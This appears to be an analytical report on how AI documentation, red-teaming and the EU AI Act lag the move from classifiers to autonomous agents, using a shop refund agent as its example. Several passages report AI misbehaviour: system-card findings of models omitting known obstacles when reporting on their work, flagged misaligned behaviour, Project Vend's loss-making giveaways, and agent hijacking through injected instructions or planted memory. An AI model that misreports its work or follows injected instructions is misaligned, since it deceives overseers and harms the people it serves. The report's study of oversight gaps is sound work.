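# Why AI oversight instruments keep lagging the form of the systems they govern

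## Oversight instruments and the forms AI systems have taken

An AI oversight instrument is a document, test, policy or law meant to reveal or limit an AI system's risks. Many of the instruments in use today were designed when AI systems either sorted things into categories or answered questions in text. Companies now also run systems that take actions, such as moving money, placing orders, and writing and running software. The older instruments mostly still apply to these systems formally, but whether they still reveal or limit risks depends on what their designers assumed about AI systems.

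### Four forms of one refund system

A system's form is how it receives input and affects the world. Four forms matter most for oversight, and a shop's refund system can take each of them in turn.

The earliest version of the system is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It marks each refund request as likely fraud or not, and an employee decides what to do next. The shop then adds a chatbot, which converses in ordinary language. If a customer asks whether worn shoes can be returned after forty days, the chatbot can explain the policy but cannot issue a refund. The next version is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human involvement. It looks up the order, checks the photograph of the torn shoe, issues the refund and books the courier. An employee may learn of the refund only from a weekly report. Eventually the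 shop runs several agents. One deals with customers, while another claims the money back from suppliers, who have their own agents. Agents that pass work or messages to one another form a multi-agent system, whether one company runs them or many.

The last three versions can all use the same model. A chatbot becomes an agent mostly through its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. A description of the model alone would not need to change when the system went from explaining refunds to paying them.

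All four forms have real counterparts, and we can roughly date when each came into wide use. For classifiers, the late 1990s is a reasonable date, though it varies by about twenty years between industries. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* dates the launch of Falcon, a neural network that detects fraudulent card payments, to 1992. By the time of Falcon 4.0, which met the year-2000 requirements, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used the system, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. Refund desks adopted classifiers much later. Around 2018, Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that Best Buy and dozens of other retailers were restricting returns according to customers' risk profiles, and that one analytics firm counted 39 of the top 100 retailers as clients.

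Chatbots are usually dated to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but they existed long before then. Joseph Weizenbaum built a conversational program, ELIZA, in the 1960s, and many companies had scripted chat windows on their websites well before 2022.

For agents, 2025 is a defensible starting date. That June the AI company Anthropic published an account of Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran a small office shop, and a year later *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) described agents as having "entered the mainstream". The refund agent is now a commercial product, which Amazon announced on 30 November 2026 (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). But products change form gradually. *Crocs Puts One AI Agent in Charge of Sales and Service* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the shoe company's agent, which recommends shoes,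 answers sizing questions, tracks orders and processes returns in a single conversation, so it is both a chatbot and an agent. Amazon's assistant for merchants also grew out of a chatbot, and *Amazon’s Seller AI Graduates From Chatbot to Operating System* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents the latest version as a way to reduce how often sellers need to ask it anything. The word "agent" is also older than these products, since Samir Chopra and Laurence White published a legal theory of "autonomous artificial agents" in 2011.

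Multi-agent systems are the hardest form to assign a date to. At Unilever, five agents read, check and enter orders that arrive by email or on paper, in about 90 seconds instead of 15 to 20 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). There is less evidence of wide use for agents that deal with agents from other firms, so the 2026 date applies only to systems that work inside one company. These dates are uncertain, so any estimate of how late an oversight instrument came is uncertain too.

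### Four families of instrument

Outsiders use documentation to learn what a system is and how it performed in tests. The standard example is the model card, a short report on a model's intended use, test results and limits.

Usage policies set out what people may do with a system, or what visitors and their software may do on a website. They are usually terms that a company writes and can change on its own.

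Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully, so that its developer can find weaknesses before others do.

Regulation covers the duties that legislatures and public authorities impose. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that has been in force since August 2024.

These families differ widely in how quickly they can be corrected. A company can change its usage policy in an afternoon, while a statute has to go back through a legislature.

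### Older accounts of why rules trail technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described what he called the dilemma of control. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. At an early stage change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but no one could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see those effects, too many other technologies depended on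 the car.

Collingridge did not trust prediction, so he argued that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to show and easy to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Croy is less convinced by the remedies, because making mistakes easy to correct costs money and nobody can tell early in a technology's life how much is worth spending. Croy also objects that Collingridge never explained when a technology counts as new. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The refund agent looks more like the electric car, because a shop that has used human clerks and then a chatbot already knows a good deal about how customers cheat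 and how chatbots go wrong. Ignorance can therefore excuse only some of the delay in writing rules for agents.

Legal scholars call a related idea the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as "the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change". It places more emphasis on speed than Collingridge's dilemma does. Collingridge's legislator lacks knowledge early on and leverage later, however fast the legislature works, whereas the pacing problem would trouble even a legislator who knew exactly what to do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) predicts that the problem will return when developers produce AI that differs markedly from what is now in use, and a change of form is one such difference.

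Some scholars dispute the idea that law is in a race with technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, objects that this claim has gone unchecked for decades, despite social and historical research on the cultural nature of technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have prompted wonder, then fear, then legislation. It argues that the resulting tailor-made rules prove brittle and protect incumbents, and that the general tools of the common law could have addressed the same problems.

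The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, also distrusts the metaphor of a race, and she replaces it with a classification of what actually goes wrong. She distinguishes four problems:

1. New conduct has no rules of its own and needs some. Railways brought physical dangers to workers and neighbours, and in 1893 the US Congress passed a statute on railway safety equipment.
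2. It is uncertain how an existing rule applies. In vitro fertilisation split the word "mother" between the woman who supplies the egg and the woman who bears the child. Whether "intelligent" software could enter into a contract was already on Bennett Moses's list of open questions in 2007.
3. A rule is too wide or too narrow. A ban on vehicles in a park, if its aim is to prevent noise and pollution, would catch a silent, harmless car and miss a loud one that hovers above the grass.
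4. A rule is obsolete because its premise no longer holds. A California statute of 1872 treated a husband as the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. Blood tests undermined that presumption, and the state changed the rule in 1980.

Rules can be vague, badly aimed or out of date for reasons unrelated to technology. Bennett Moses argues that a careful drafter can settle in advance whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but cannot settle the status of something nobody has imagined. Lawmakers may then be slow to respond even if they made no mistake at the start. Her companion essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007), calls such legal problems "relatively rare and quite specific". Traffic rules, for example, apply to cars with electric windows without the need for a new statute. A change of form causes trouble only if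 it alters something on which the rule depended.

### Lag in time and lag in fit

Lag in time is the delay between a form's wide use and the first instrument written for it. This delay can be measured where new conduct has no rule at all. Bennett Moses's other three problems arise even though a rule exists, and a length of time does not capture them. Lag in fit occurs when an instrument applies to a new form on paper but contains the wrong questions for it.

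Suppose the shop has a reporting template from its classifier days, which requires it to state how often the system wrongly flags honest customers. The shop can complete the same template for its refund agent, truthfully and on time, but readers won't learn how much money the agent can pay out without approval. A new template with "agent" in its title would be more recent, but it wouldn't fix this if it repeated the old questions.

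Gardhouse and colleagues examined how the EU AI Act applies to agents and concluded that the difficulties "do not primarily concern regulatory scope, but regulatory fit". Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The problem is the Act's assumption that risks trace back to a single technical artefact, which someone can assess at a fixed point in time and attribute to a known set of actors. This is a legal reading of only one statute, and the article does record a gap in scope, since firms that supply the tools agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories. The conclusion that most of the difficulty is one of fit is still persuasive, largely because of how agents fail.

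Project Vend, the opening example in Gardhouse and colleagues' article, shows this on a small scale. Claude had to stock an office vending machine, set prices and make a profit. It found products that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. In a second round, Anthropic used better models and oversight tools and added another agent as "CEO", and results in the company's own offices improved substantially. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. No single output accounts for these losses, and a discount can look like good service on its own, so a reviewer who checked answers one at a time would have missed the problem in both offices. A test in Anthropic's offices would also have been a poor guide to what happened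 at the newspaper. The sums were trivial, though, and two offices are too few to generalize from.

### Five assumptions

Any oversight instrument must specify, explicitly or implicitly, what it describes, what triggers a duty, what counts as failure, who is responsible for it and when the check takes place. For the refund system, the answers to these questions change once it begins to act.

| Assumption | When the refund system is a classifier | When it consists of agents |
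|---|---|---|
| The thing described | One model with one task | A model together with its tools, memory and permissions, which the shop can alter at any time |
| The trigger | The declared use, fraud screening | What the system is able to do, such as pay out money |
| The failure looked for | A wrong label on a request | A run of steps, each defensible, that ends in a loss |
| The responsible party | The shop or the vendor of the model | The shop, the model's developer, the makers of the tools and the suppliers whose agents reply |
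| The moment of assessment | Before launch | Before launch, and again when tools, customers or other agents change |

The premise that Gardhouse and colleagues criticise combines three of these five: the thing described, the responsible party and the moment of assessment. Each of the five can also fail separately. For example, a red team might test for the right failure, such as a customer talking a refund agent into overpaying, but test only once, months before the shop doubles the agent's spending limit.

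### A test for robust designs

Some instruments survive a change of form, but it is easy to count too many, because a broad enough rule applies to everything. Bennett Moses illustrates this with car safety. A rule that requires anti-lock brakes favours one device, while a rule that sets a stopping distance treats all existing brakes alike but is unfair to a future car that brakes poorly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Only something like a duty on everyone to preserve human life would cover every future technology, and no manufacturer would design a safer car because of it.

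A design therefore needs more than broad wording to count as robust. It qualifies if it was written before the new form of AI system existed, someone applied it to that form without amending it, and this led to a decision or a change in someone's conduct.

Bennett Moses gives one example of a legal rule that covered a new technology as written and another of a rule that was thought to need updating. In the first, a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature. Earlier courts had accepted a typed name at the end of a telegram, and the judge reached the same result for email without waiting for a new statute. The second is the US federal rule on discovery, which governs the material that parties to a lawsuit must hand over. Its drafters in the 1930s listed documents, books, photographs and the like, and by 1970 their successors thought it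 necessary to add computer data.

A decision can pass the test and still be a bad one. Nineteenth-century Illinois courts applied existing property categories to railways without waiting for new ones. In one case the Illinois Supreme Court held that a rail line was a public thoroughfare, so the company did not have to fence it. The railway also won a later case that reached the opposite answer to the same question.

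## Model cards, system cards and what they leave out about agents

A model card is a set of headings with short entries under them, so anyone can find its assumptions by filling it in for a new kind of system and seeing which entries stop making sense. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and illustrated it with two classifiers. It called for developers to publish one or two pages with every model they release.

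Mitchell and colleagues objected that people learned of a model's errors only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later research with colleagues showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides such a pattern, so Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results by group and by combinations, such as age and sex together.

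### Nine headings and two classifiers

The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections. Model Details covers who built the model, when, and its version and type. Under Intended Use, developers list the uses and users they had in mind and the uses they rule out. Factors covers whatever might change performance: groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environmental conditions such as poor light or humid air. Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data and Quantitative Analyses deal with testing and the data behind it. The last two sections are Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations.

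The first example card describes a smile detector, which the researchers trained and tested on a public collection of celebrity photographs. They suggest using it to find smiling pictures or describe images to blind people. They rule out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs judged appearance rather than feeling. When the model marked an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

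The second card covers a classifier that scores the toxicity of online comments. The testers put identity terms into template sentences and compared the scores. The classifier's first version did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version scored the terms more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a reason to update the card with each release.

Both cards depend on knowing the right answer for every test item. Suppose the shop tests its refund classifier on 1,000 past requests, 50 of them fraudulent. The classifier flags 60, and 40 of those really are fraud. The four error rates that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for classifiers then come out as follows:

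- The false negative rate is the share of fraud that the classifier missed: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest requests that it flagged: 20 of 950, or about 2%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flags that were wrong: 20 of 60, or 33%.
- The false omission rate is the share of unflagged requests that were fraud: 10 of 940, or about 1%.

Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data and Quantitative Analyses depend on this kind of arithmetic, while Intended Use requires a task narrow enough to name. Mitchell and colleagues also allow for models that aren't classifiers, and suggest comparing translation systems by a standard quality score and speech recognisers by their word errors. But these models still produce one output for each input, which a tester can compare with a reference answer.

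### The same card for a refund agent

| Section | Entry for the refund classifier | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | A fraud model, version 3, from a named vendor | A general-purpose model, with no line for its scaffold |
| Intended Use | Flag likely fraud for an employee to review | "Handle returns", which includes judging photographs and paying out money |
| Factors | Customer group, product type, photograph quality | The same, and every message, web page and tool result the agent reads |
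| Metrics | Four error rates at a chosen threshold | Money wrongly paid, steps taken without approval, cases left half finished |
| Evaluation Data | Past requests with known outcomes | Simulated customers or a live trial |
| Quantitative Analyses | Error rates for each group | Results for whole runs, which vary from one attempt to the next |

The most damaging change is the one under Evaluation Data. The shop can test a classifier on last year's requests because the classifier's verdict does not alter the request, but an agent's choices affect what happens next. If the agent asks for a second photograph, the customer may send one, give up or lose their temper, and the shop cannot tell which from last year's records.

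The template has no heading for the agent's tools or permissions, including how much it can pay out without approval, because a classifier has none. The nearest equivalent is a warning about use. The toxicity classifier's developers meant it to support human moderators and ruled out fully automated moderation. A similar warning for the refund system would rule out refunds that nobody reviews, but issuing those is the agent's whole job.

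The toxicity card has one sentence on memory: the classifier ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. A refund agent that remembers earlier conversations needs a longer entry, because a customer who discovers this could plant a false promise in one conversation and try to collect on it in a later one.

A classifier finishes as soon as it produces a label, so its model card doesn't need to explain how to stop it. For a shop's agent, a reader would want to know who can stop it partway through a task, and what happens if it has paid a refund but not yet booked the courier. The template has no place for this information. It also has no place for the suppliers' agents, unless the shop lists them under "environment", which covers conditions such as light and humidity.

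The Ethical Considerations section suits agents much better. In it, the developer identifies who might be harmed and assesses how likely and how bad the harm would be, none of which requires a labelled test set. Mitchell and colleagues also described their list of sections as incomplete and adaptable. A careful developer could therefore add headings for tools and spending limits, but would have to think of them without a prompt from the template.

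### From models to systems to agents

System cards were an early attempt to document more than the model alone. Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris proposed one version in 2022, for AI-based decisions in public policy. AI companies now use the name for the long reports they publish with major releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page from autumn 2026 lists a "model card" for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and "system cards" for most other releases.

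OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (23 January 2025) covers an agent that uses a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a cursor and keyboard. The card's main novelty is that it describes and grades actions. It separates the task a user sets, such as buying shoes, from the steps involved, such as paying at the checkout, and grades both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It also sorts risks by whether the user asks for something harmful, the model makes a mistake, or a website attacks the agent. The last case is agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in data make an agent act against its user's wishes. OpenAI calls it prompt injection.

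OpenAI then counted mistakes by their consequences. It gave a version of Operator without safeguards 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email, which OpenAI estimates cut the risk by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. A shop would learn more from these figures than from an error rate per label, although OpenAI chose the 100 tasks itself and the sample is small.

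OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o, and the Operator card reuses that model's risk ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity. In one of the new tests OpenAI did run, GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts and Operator in only 10%. OpenAI attributes the gap to Operator reading long strings of characters off a screen, which it often gets wrong. A rating borrowed from GPT-4o would therefore have overstated Operator's risk here, but with another tool it could understate the risk.

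OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) goes further towards describing a scaffold. It lists the agent's tools (a browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive) and some of their limits. At launch, for example, the terminal could fetch little beyond images and certain datasets. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a hijacker could not extract its contents. The card also covers one kind of stopping, in which the agent pauses in a sensitive place such as an email account if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. OpenAI had introduced this safeguard with Operator.

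ChatGPT agent's confirmation results are more detailed than Operator's. The agent asked for confirmation first in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of tests that involved completing a financial transaction. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, which is worse than the 92% and 98% that two versions of Operator refused.

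Much of the card still consists of chatbot tests. In one, a user gives a name more common among men or women and asks for a fairy tale, and a grader checks the reply for stereotypes. Such tests still make sense because ChatGPT agent holds conversations, but browsing can distort some of their scores in either direction. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4%, while the earlier model o3 scored 95.4% with browsing. OpenAI investigated the gap and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key. Browsing can also raise scores, because an agent may find the answer to a reasoning problem online instead of working it out. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

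### What the makers of thirty agents publish

Both of those cards come from one of the largest developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines the wider market. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were publicly available, suited to general tasks and able to act with little supervision. Each also had to meet a measure of significance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using only public information as of 31 December 2025, and did not test the agents themselves. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

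Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries | Entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
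| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

Only 227 of the 1,350 entries across all 45 fields were empty, which puts the share outside the safety fields at about 8%. Developers evidently document their agents, but write about features and prices far more readily than about safety.

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only Claude Code had information under all eight safety headings. Four agents that run on their own, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way to stop them.

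An empty entry does not prove that a company skipped the work, because some firms test in private and the researchers read only English and Mandarin. They also recorded only facts about the agent itself, so a developer that relied on the underlying model's card got no credit for it. That choice is fair for a shop that wants to know how an agent handles refunds. Staufer and colleagues point out that the behaviour that matters for safety comes from planning, tools and memory as well as from the model. Their selection also favours prominent companies, so the figures may not hold for smaller ones.

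Enterprise agents have the least information in their safety entries, and they are the agents a shop would most likely buy. One example is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates. HubSpot lists security and privacy certifications and names the firm that tested the system by trying to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the firm's methods or results. Enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. A valid certificate for these can leave out how often the agent makes errors such as paying the wrong customer.

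### How far the format has stretched

The leading developers' cards now contain a good deal about agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on agentic tasks, on whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, and on misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments. OpenAI's safety overview for the model describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

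Some newer findings concern failures that a classifier could not have. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), relays OpenAI's finding that the new models behave much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. A refund agent that did this might report a return as settled without mentioning that the courier had refused the booking.

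Anthropic's cards have changed too. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) covers a single model in two configurations with different safeguards, so it already describes more than a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for the successor, Fable 5.2, has a chapter on agentic safety and a section on hijacking. Anthropic also corrects cards after release. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, it fixed several details, including one about the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business.

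Adding tests to a model card does not always make it more informative. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports how well the model resisted hijacking attempts that arrive through its tools, but discloses that both test sets came from the same data as its training examples. Readers can therefore infer little from a good score about how the model would handle attacks unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, since few outsiders could have discovered it.

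Coverage of multi-agent use is thinner. The GPT-6 Astra card goes further than the cards of 2025, with a section on "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication" that covers proactive searches and how the model engages with messages from external agents. But the refund agent deals with suppliers' agents on purpose, and the shop needs to know whether it bargains well and whom it believes. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, includes advice on subagents, which take on parts of a larger task. It also covers approvals and "early stopping", but it uses that term for a model that quits before the work is done, while overseers usually worry about a model that keeps going when it should stop.

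Flexibility also makes cards harder to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models, counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. A buyer comparing two models must first work out which headings correspond.

The format adapted, but only because a few developers kept rewriting it. A card limited to the 2018 headings would not have included OpenAI's count of irreversible mistakes or its list of terminal restrictions. The practice of publishing test results with each release carried over more easily than the template did. Even the best of these cards describes only how a model or product behaved in its developer's own tests. OpenAI cannot report the refund limit that a particular shop has set, and the shop has no card of its own in which to report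 it.

### Agent cards and policy cards

Staufer and colleagues present their 45 fields as an "agent card" and know of no comparable format for agents except the one in their previous index. The fields cover most of what the 2018 template lacks, including tools, memory, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. The card covers interaction with other agents through a field on the technical standards that let systems work together. It also records autonomy on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. HubSpot's Breeze is between levels 1 and 3 while a customer is designing an agent, and at level 5 once events such as a database change trigger the agent automatically. A refund agent that staff check through a weekly report would also be at level 5.

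This is a clear improvement for comparing products, but it is less useful as a record of one shop's system. Outside researchers fill in the card from public sources, and the completed entries average 14 words. For platforms where customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues describe the most capable version a customer could readily set up. The shop would have to complete the card itself and revise it whenever it changed a tool or a limit.

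*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a file of rules that software can read and that stays with the agent while it runs. The file sets out what the agent may do, what it must not do and what evidence it must keep. If the shop capped refunds at $100, its scaffold could check the file and block a $500 refund, whereas a model card can only inform a reader. Its weakness is that it contains no test results, so a reader would learn the cap but not how often customers talk the agent into $99 refunds that the shop does not owe.

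## Legal triggers: intended purpose and training compute

Most of the documents described so far are voluntary, and a developer that leaves agents out of them usually breaks no rule. The EU AI Act imposes duties, but only once a system or model meets a legal trigger. For an AI system, the main trigger is its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, while a deployer is anyone who uses it professionally. For a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks and build into other products, the heaviest duties depend mostly on how much computation was used to train it. A shop that connects its chatbot to its payment system may change neither the chatbot's intended purpose nor the model's training compute.

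### How the Act came to have two triggers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. It classified systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. This suited the AI products of the time, because a vendor of software that sorts CVs or flags fraud can state its purpose, and a regulator can judge the risk from that.

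A statement of purpose is much less informative for ChatGPT, which people used for homework, medical questions and computer code within weeks of its release in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, was already working on rules for general-purpose systems. Its position of 6 December 2022 would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to them through a later measure. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for developers of what it called foundation models. The final Act, published in July 2024, kept the rules for systems and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. An agent built on such a model can fall under both sets of rules, as Staes-Polet points out in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*.

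Lawmakers also rewrote the definition of an AI system. The 2021 version covered software that used techniques from an annexed list and worked towards "human-defined objectives". The final version drops the list and covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives" and infer how to produce outputs that can influence their surroundings. The wording closely follows a definition that the OECD revised in November 2023. The new version fits agents better. A shop that tells its agent to "handle returns" leaves it to work out most of the intermediate goals, and under the old wording a vendor could have argued that no human had defined them.

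### The refund agent under Article 6

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or the safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. The second is when its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, but the duties for Annex III systems now start only in December 2027.

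The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make intended purpose the only test for whether a system falls under Annex III. The draft came out in May and apparently had no final version by early December. It says human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change what a system is for. A vendor therefore could not escape the rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Retail refunds are not on the Annex III list, so the shop's old fraud classifier was not high-risk, and the agent that pays refunds by itself isn't either. The shop can therefore remove a real reviewer without triggering any new duty.

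The table applies Annex III to several tasks, most of which the shop might give its system.

| Task | Relevant use in Annex III | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag suspicious refund requests for an employee | None | No |
| Pay refunds without approval | None | No |
| Decide which customers may pay in instalments | Creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detect forged payslips in instalment applications | Creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection | No |
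| Rank returns staff by their mistakes | Management of workers | Yes |
| Flag suspicious benefit claims for a public official | Public assistance benefits | Yes |

The first and last tasks are technically almost the same. The European Commission treats the benefits system as high-risk because a flag can delay or end someone's access to essential support, even though an official makes the decision. A wrong flag at the shop may cost a customer the price of a pair of shoes. Intended purpose is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a decision matters to the person affected, but a poor guide to how much a system can do unsupervised, which is the difference between the first two rows.

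Whether the instalment example is covered depends on what counts as an essential service. The European Commission includes consumer credit but excludes leisure loans and premium credit cards, and a provider that claims its system serves only non-essential purposes must demonstrate this to the authorities. This part of Annex III covers a system that both assesses customers and sets the price of credit, but not one that only sets the price. The exception for fraud detection applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, even when its output later feeds into a credit decision.

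A provider can also exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3), on the basis of its own assessment. The system must do no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has finished
- detect departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

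The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability or finances. However, profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. The fraud classifier may well profile customers, but Annex III does not list its purpose.

Agents make the exemption harder to apply because one task can pass through several of them. Suppose the shop splits instalment applications among four agents. One collects bank statements, another turns them into a table, a third estimates whether the customer will pay, and the last writes to the customer. Turning documents into a table is clerical work that could qualify for an exemption. Under the Commission's draft, though, the four agents count as a single high-risk system because together they influence the decision. The draft mentions agentic systems by name here, and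 the combined system is a sensible unit to regulate.

The scope of this rule is less clear. One paragraph applies it to linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, denies the exemption to anything that is part of an agentic system. A third keeps the exemption for preparatory work that is genuinely separable. If the shop has a translation agent that serves every department and occasionally translates a bank statement, a lawyer could find support for arguing either that the agent is exempt or that it isn't.

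A system that is not high-risk must still follow other rules. Since August 2026 the Act's transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people, and its ban on harmful manipulation covers the refund agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that providers are subject to several other EU laws, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. But the duties that deal most directly with how well a system works apply only to high-risk systems.

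### When a user gives the agent a new task

Suppose a vendor sells the agent to handle returns, and a manager at the shop tells it to decide who can pay in instalments as well. The agent may need no new software, since the model can already read a bank statement and give an opinion on it. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The shop could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system by typing one instruction, even though it built no part of the system.

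Since its adoption in 2024, the Act has required the original provider to cooperate with the new one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in June 2026, made this duty more specific. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes, and give access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be adapted for high-risk use. A cautious vendor can therefore avoid it, which would leave the shop with obligations it can hardly meet alone.

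The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. It would help if these settled how lasting an instruction must be to change a system's intended purpose. An employee who asks the refund agent just once whether a customer seems creditworthy has given it a new task, but it would be odd to say the employee has changed its intended purpose. If the employee asks every day, it is less clear whether the purpose has changed. This question did not arise for the fraud classifier because it could only flag fraud.

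The vendor may also have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that advertises an agent for "any back-office task" cannot avoid this classification just by ruling out credit checks in its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification because it had been unclear whether authorities could look beyond a provider's stated purpose.

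This adapts the test to general-purpose systems by adding capability to what was a test of declared use, but vendors still control much of the outcome. If the manual, contract and advertisements all limit the agent to returns, it stays outside Annex III even if it could assess credit. Under the passage, vendors are to describe these limits clearly and consistently, but they don't have to build them into the software.

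### Accuracy without a right answer

Once the instalment agent is high-risk, Article 15 requires it to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

This works quite well for a classifier that scores applicants, because the vendor can test it on past cases with known outcomes. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy in this sense presupposes a standard for whether an output is correct. They cite the Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 described accuracy as the ability to make correct judgements, such as classifying information correctly.

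Many tasks for agents have no such standard. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The shop's instalment agent would face a smaller version of this problem when a customer misses two payments. It could extend the plan, waive a fee or stop further credit, and a sensible employee might choose any of these. Requiring consistency adds little, because in practice testers measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

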